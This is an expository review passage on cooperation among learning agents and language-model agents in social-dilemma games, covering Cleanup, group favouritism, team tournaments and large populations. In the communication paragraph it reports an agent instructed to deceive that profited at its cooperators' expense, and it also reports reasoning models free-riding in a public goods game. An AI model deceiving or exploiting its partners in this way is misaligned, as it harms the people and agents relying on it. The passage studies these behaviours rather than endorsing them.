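Real groups often overlap, and some people have more connections than others. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in networks and had each one add the rewards of certain neighbours to its own. They compared three rules, under which an agent cared about:

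- **All neighbours**, meaning every agent it had a direct link to.
- **Clique members**, meaning neighbours who belonged to the same closed triangle, in which each of three agents has a link to both of the others.
- **Critical connectors**, meaning neighbours on the shortest route to the agent that links the most others together.

Each rule led to a consistent pattern in Cleanup. When agents cared about all their neighbours, an agent with the most links became the main cleaner and earned the least. In a star-shaped network, where four outer agents are linked only to a central one, the central agent did nothing but clean in all five runs. This follows from the weights, because the central agent gains as much from an apple that any outer agent eats as from one it eats itself, while each outer agent gains only from the apples that it and the central agent eat.

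When agents cared about the other members of their clique, the clique split into cleaners and pickers, while agents outside it never cleaned. In a five-agent network with one triangle, two of the three clique members cleaned and the third picked, while both outsiders picked for themselves. The outsiders benefited from the clique's cleaning because everyone used the same river, and they ended up with more apples than the clique's members did. The team-focused agents in the credo experiments had helped a third team in much the same way.

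Under the rule about critical connectors, the agent in the central position, which all the others favoured, became the free-rider. It hardly ever cleaned, while other agents cleaned so that it could eat.

Gao and Ventresca also studied Harvest, a game like Commons Harvest in which agents can fire the same punishing beam as in Cleanup. Within cliques, one agent usually fired about three times as often as the other members, to its own detriment. Outsiders fired more than clique members. Gao and Ventresca interpret the firing within cliques as a sacrifice to protect the clique's apples, and the outsiders' firing as selfish competition. The same action could therefore help or harm others, though the researchers inferred its purpose from how often agents fired and what they earned.

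The rewards of an agent's neighbours are added to its own, so an agent with four neighbours is more altruistic by design than an agent with one. This makes the effect of an agent's position difficult to separate from the effect of how much weight it gives to others' rewards. The credo model avoids this problem by making the weights add up to 1.

### What the agents can tell us about people

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play a version of Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute rounds in which players could recognise one another by colour and see how much each had recently cleaned. In another seven rounds, all the other players had the same colour, and each player could see only their own cleaning record. Groups cleaned more and earned more when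 players were identifiable.

The researchers trained 120 learning agents for each condition and found the same difference. Each agent received a penalty when it cleaned less than its group's average, and a penalty about one-fifteenth as large when it cleaned more. The first penalty represented a wish to protect one's reputation, and the second a dislike of being taken advantage of. The agents did not share rewards. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the information about how much others had cleaned.

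The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents cooperated less in the anonymous condition partly because the researchers had disrupted the information that the agents' penalties depended on. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation drives people in this game, and they accept that other models might fit the results equally well. The identifiable condition also gave human players both colours and a display of everyone's contributions, so we don't know which of the two mattered.

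In the identifiable condition, both people and agents relied more on taking turns, although they could have divided the river into territories. This second similarity is more interesting because nobody built it into the agents. Groups that took turns more also tended to earn more.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing into territories. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarce, so a player in the orchard can learn to treat the departure as a cue to clean. Territories are harder to discover because five agents moving at random will almost never stay in five separate areas. If this explanation is right, people and agents may behave alike because they face the same problem, even if they think about it very differently.

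The agents also needed much more practice than people. Each agent trained on 100 million steps, while each person played 28,000 after a short series of tutorials. The settings for apples and pollution also differed, because people react more slowly than agents.

The human players took turns, whereas agents that shared their rewards often became permanent cleaners or pickers. People probably took turns because they kept the points they earned. A permanent cleaner in the credo experiments received part of the reward for every apple the others ate, but a person who only cleaned would have earned almost nothing. People don't always take turns, however. In Pilgrim and colleagues' coin game, successful groups usually relied on the same contributors round after round.

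## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Unlike the agents in Cleanup, an agent built on a language model starts the game with habits from its training, first on a vast amount of text and then on being a helpful assistant. It receives the rules, the payoffs and the history of play as text, and replies with a move. In most of the experiments below, the model does not change during the game, so payoffs inform the agent through its prompt but don't train it. A designer who wants such an agent to consider its team's interests usually instructs it to do so.

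A language model's habits can influence its choices more than the payoffs do. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercial models, each in groups of six copies. Each agent had 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120, everyone lost their savings with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. When that probability was zero, agents could only lose by contributing, yet four of the five models contributed. Four models also gave about an equal share of the target at every probability above zero.

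In separate questions, several models correctly picked the plan with the higher expected payoff at each level of risk, but they kept contributing about the same amount. Replacing loaded phrases with neutral ones made little difference. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own final payoff mattered, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. So when copies of a model cooperate, they may simply be dividing the target by the number of players.

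### A team account that is best for everyone

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports the largest comparison that includes a private, a team and a common account. It covers 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in six games. In the standard set-up, two groups of five copies of the same model played 50 times.

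In the three-account game, each agent had ten tokens. The experimenters doubled the tokens in a team's account and divided them among its members. They multiplied the tokens in the common account by 1.5 and divided them among all ten players. One token therefore has these effects:

| Account | The player gets | Each teammate gets | Each outsider gets | Team total | System total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
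| Private | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Team | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Common | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The team account is best for the team and also for the system. If everyone uses it, each player ends with 20, compared with 15 if everyone uses the common account and 10 if everyone keeps their tokens. The game sets self against team, but it fails the condition that the common account must produce the largest total, so a loyal team member never has to choose between the team and the system. (The paper gives the team size as four, five or eight in different places, but the two multipliers rank the system totals in the same way for any size.)

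With teams of five, a common multiplier between 2 and 4 would have created the three-way conflict. At 3, for example, a token in the common account would return 0.3 to each player, or 3 in total. A token in the team account returns more to each teammate (0.4) but less in total (2).

Only 2.4 per cent of play in this game came close to the best outcome. Kumar and colleagues scored only the tokens in the team account, so this figure doesn't measure how selfish the models were. An agent that gave everything to the common account, perhaps to be fair to both groups, would look as uncooperative as one that kept everything. British participants in Catola and colleagues' experiment also gave to a common account with this weakness.

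### Games that both groups must win

In other games in the set, neither group can succeed without the other. In the weakest-link game, each of the ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. Each player earns 10 if all choose 10, but if even one player in either group chooses 0, everyone who chose 10 loses 10.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the part that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Workers in two teams draw units from a shared pool of 200 to build up the quality of their work, and pay 1 for each unit they draw. A team's output is:

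output = 1,000 × (share of the pool that remains) × (product of its five members' qualities)

A worker's quality is the number of units drawn, divided by ten. Every worker receives 20 if both teams produce at least 50, and otherwise nobody receives anything. If all ten workers draw 6, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and each worker earns 14. But if one team's members draw 9 each, the pool shrinks and the other team's output falls to about 49, so both teams get nothing.

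Models did best in the weakest-link game, where 64 per cent of play was near the optimum. They did worst in a commons game in which every token left in a shared pool produced 3 for the group, where 0.5 per cent of play was near the optimum. Some small models chose numbers close to the maximum in several games. These choices may have reflected neither cooperation nor greed, although they looked cooperative when the number meant effort and greedy when it meant taking from the commons.

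Kumar and colleagues then asked whether behaviour in the games predicts how well a model works in a team. They put the same models to work on four scientific data sets. Four teams of two or three agents handled the data, modelling, evaluation and writing in turn, and shared a single budget of $0.50 to $10. A team could ask an earlier one to redo its work, at a cost to everybody. Another language model judged the final reports.

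The associations point in different directions. Each row gives the change in a score between 0 and 1 when a model's average in the game was one standard deviation higher:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| More units drawn in the O-Ring game | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| More tokens to the team account | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |

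Models that gave more to their team in the three-account game produced less complete reports, even though such giving was best for everyone in that game. The O-Ring result is the most consistent but is hard to interpret. A worker contributes by drawing units, and the best amount is 6, so a model that drew less may have been showing restraint or shirking.

These predictions also rest on less data than the analysis's 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions suggest, because each model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its combinations. The estimates for six games and five other characteristics, such as size and mathematical ability, are effectively based on 41 models, so the stated margins of error are probably too narrow. The games may still be an inexpensive way to screen models, but the evidence doesn't identify one cooperative trait that improves every part of the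 work.

### What agents have seen their group do

Kumar and colleagues' agents had no particular reason to favour their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examined where such favouritism comes from, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent then made a series of single decisions that differed in just one respect, such as whether it could see the group names.

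Earlier studies had found that a bare label is enough to make language models favour their group. In those studies, though, the agents could not keep any points, so generosity cost nothing. Chen repeated the test with an option to keep them. For the 12 models that had shown a strong effect, the label's influence fell from about 6 points to about 2. (Favouritism here means the points an agent gives to its own side minus the points it gives to the other.)

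The history of play had a larger effect when agents had to give up something of their own to give to others. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, seeing the ten rounds of play increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points. It also affected how agents treated strangers who carried a group's label but had never played.

Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones to find out what in the history had this effect. The table gives favouritism, in points, for five of the models. The first column shows how much real play added to the effect of the label, and the other columns show favouritism after scripted rounds.

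| Model | Real play | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy teammate, generous outsider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

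Agents mostly copied the behaviour they had seen in their own group, even when that behaviour favoured the other group. Chen concludes that this is conformity rather than attachment to the group. In the condition shown in the last column, the groups favoured their own members, but the teammate the agent could choose had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. The stronger models rewarded the outsider, while GPT-4.1 mini still favoured its teammate.

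Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all split their points almost evenly after real play, but Astra and Opus 5.5 responded differently to a scripted history in which each group favoured itself. Astra had opened every real game with an even split, so its history contained only even splits. After the scripted history, it favoured its own group too. It did so when shown only other agents' past choices (5.0 points), but hardly at all when shown only choices attributed to itself (0.2). Opus 5.5 barely followed the partisan script, although it did copy generosity towards the other group. A test in which copies of one model play only each other could therefore miss how that model would behave among other agents that favour their own group.

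Favouritism in Chen's game also leaves the system's total unchanged, because the agent's decision affects only who gets the ten points. The experiment therefore measures how partisan agents become, but it can't show whether favouritism makes the whole group poorer.

### Competition between groups

Competition between human teams can raise cooperation within them. Tonini and Galke (2025) looked for a similar effect in three small language models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. The title refers to a theory that repeated contact combined with rivalry between groups produces more cooperation than either does alone.

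Six copies of a model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. In one, there were no teams and everyone played everyone. In another, two teams of three played only against each other. In the combined version, agents also played their own teammates. Here is how often they cooperated:

| Model | No teams | Two teams, rivals only | Two teams, rivals and teammates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
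| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it did worst on questions about how the game worked.

The instructions changed along with the tournament, so rivalry is not the only possible explanation. Agents without teams were told to get the highest personal score, those in the version with rivals only were told to get the highest group score, and those in the combined version were told to get both. Two teammates who cooperate earn 6 points between them, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent told to seek a high group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate even if no other team exists.

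The same goal may explain why Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they did not know whether the partner was one of their two teammates or one of their three opponents. On average, an agent that cooperates in that round loses its team 0.8 points if the partner cooperates and gains it 0.6 if the partner defects. The team therefore benefits if fewer than about 43 per cent of partners cooperate. In the combined version, 39 per cent did for Qwen3 and 43 per cent for Phi-4. A tournament with team scores but no rival team would help to separate the effect of the goal from that of competition.

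Some of Chen's results also count against a general rallying effect. Chen wrote a continuation of the game in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Across the 15 models, favouritism did not change in a consistent direction. It rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1. Mistreatment by an agent's own group had a much clearer effect. On most models, the victims stopped giving to uninvolved teammates and kept 8 or 9 of their ten points. Their sense of belonging recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders than when the offenders apologised or the points were returned.

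### Hundreds of agents

Asking a language model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either selfish or collective strategies. They could run the resulting 9,216 programs in groups of up to 256, and a person could inspect the programs before use.

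They then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and the attitude of a user who was earning more. The groups were temporary and had no teams inside them. After 2,000 generations, the outcome depended heavily on group size. In this table, efficiency runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
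|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will consist only of collective users by chance, but practically no group of 64 will. All-collective groups do well, and others copy them.

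In the public goods game, larger groups also weakened the incentive to contribute. The experimenters always doubled the contributions and divided them among the whole group, so a contributor got back 0.50 of each unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Part of the collapse may come from this weaker incentive rather than from the number of agents itself.

A larger population can help cooperation if its groups stay small. Huynh and colleagues also let agents imitate higher earners, in games that always had six players. Within one game, whoever contributes less earns at least as much, so a population of six favoured the model that contributed least. In a randomly mixed population of 30, members of successful groups could be compared with members of failed ones, and selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. The two studies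 agree with Traulsen and Nowak's result that many small groups are better for cooperation than a few large ones, although the groups in these studies, unlike theirs, did not last.

Willis and colleagues' programs could not talk to each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which four copies of Gemma 3 12B could send messages while they chose between harvesting apples and cleaning. One agent was instructed to deceive and the other three to be benevolent. The deceiver earned 7.1 per round with messages and 3.8 without, while the others each earned 1.4 with messages and 2.1 without. Communication therefore helped the system, raising the group's total from 10.2 to 11.3, but made the cooperators worse off. When a neutral agent replaced the deceiver, messages lowered the total because the agents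 cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. Fully system-focused agents had made a similar mistake in Cleanup.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Some language models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that several such models were worse at cooperating. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round. In each round, they could join an institution whose members could reward or punish each other.

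The four ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never gave 5 or less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and 69 per cent of its choices were free-riding, meaning contributions of 5 or less. In one case, the reason in its output was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. The free-riding rate was 51 per cent for o1-preview and 30 per cent for o3-mini on its highest setting, but each of those figures comes from a single run. On lower settings, o3-mini rarely or never gave so little.

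Kumar and colleagues found no such pattern a year later. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for all) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), reasoning variants were 0.02 further from the best outcome than non-reasoning ones, with a margin of error from 0.07 closer to 0.11 further. Their comparison is fairer in one way, because it includes models that can run with or without reasoning on the same parameters. The models in the 2025 study differed in many ways besides reasoning.

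The two results could both be true, however, because the studies measured different things. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured contributions to one public good, while Kumar and colleagues averaged over six games and counted giving too much as a mistake. Reasoning could make a model contribute less in every game and still leave this average unchanged, if contributions moved closer to the optimum in some games and further from it in others. The 2025 models are also several generations old. The studies suggest that reasoning does not make all models selfish, but they leave open whether it encourages free-riding in particular games.

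### Wording and likeness to people

These agents read the game as text, so results might depend on how the rules are worded. Kumar and colleagues rewrote their prompts in a more conversational style, and the average result changed by only 0.007 on the same scale. Chen found much larger effects on some models. Rewriting the task in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to −0.1, while nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings. An average over 41 models and six games can hide such changes, particularly if they go in opposite directions.

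Huynh and colleagues found that neutral wording in the prompt had little effect on agents, while a sentence about the agent's own payoff, which changes the stated goal, had a large effect. This is a good reason to compare teams only under identical goals, which Tonini and Galke did not do.

Another question is whether these agents can stand in for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with results from human experiments. Eight of 11 models gave amounts within a human-like range in the first round of a public goods game, but none did by the last round. People usually give less as such a game goes on, but seven of the models gave more and three gave the same amount at the end as at the start.

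Groups of agents can match people's average cooperation over time even when the individual agents don't behave like people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language-model agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and studied the one whose average cooperation came closest to the human average, so some agreement was to be expected. Like the people, its agents cooperated less after the early rounds and then settled down. But they varied less from one another than people did. On a grid network, individual rates of cooperation had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. Making a fifth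 of the players choose at random improved parts of the match, but it didn't bring the other agents' decision rules closer to people's.

Differences between individuals can decide whether a team succeeds. In Pilgrim and colleagues' coin game, four of six players had to choose the common account to reach the threshold. If the same four people contribute every time, the group always reaches it. If each of the six contributes at random with probability two-thirds, the average contribution is the same, but the group reaches the threshold in only 68 per cent of rounds. A simulation that matches the average contribution could therefore mispredict which account a group can sustain.

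### Teams against the system

None of these experiments gives agents both a team account that is best for the team and a common account that is best for everyone. *Avalon-M1*, which tests how training on collective rewards carries over to new situations, comes closer to a conflict between teams. In one test, agents could spend tokens against another team. They spent 56 per cent of their tokens this way after 50 steps of training and about 2 per cent between steps 150 and 165, but the share later rose part of the way back.

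Training agents for a collective goal did not steadily make them more hostile to outsiders or more cooperative. In a public goods game without punishment, contributions by one version of the model, Avalon-M1-Mini, peaked at step 100, collapsed at step 150 and only partly recovered. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. The agents may have spent less against rivals out of goodwill, or because they had become more reluctant to spend tokens on anything.

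Willis and colleagues mention a case outside experiments in which the system did suffer. Programs competing to collect training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down. These crawlers benefited the companies that ran them but harmed a resource that others also used. A crawler can do this without being a language-model agent, and the case does not show how often agents cause such harm.

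The same conflict could arise within one company. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) advise organisations that control all of their own agents. They point out that departments tend to automate their work separately, although an agent that processes new employees must coordinate with others that set up computer access and pay. They list mixed motives as one of six main ways such systems fail. They recommend starting with simulations and increasing the agents' exposure to real work in stages, while comparing the results with a suitable baseline. The paper explains how to look for the problem but doesn't report measurements of how deployed teams behave.
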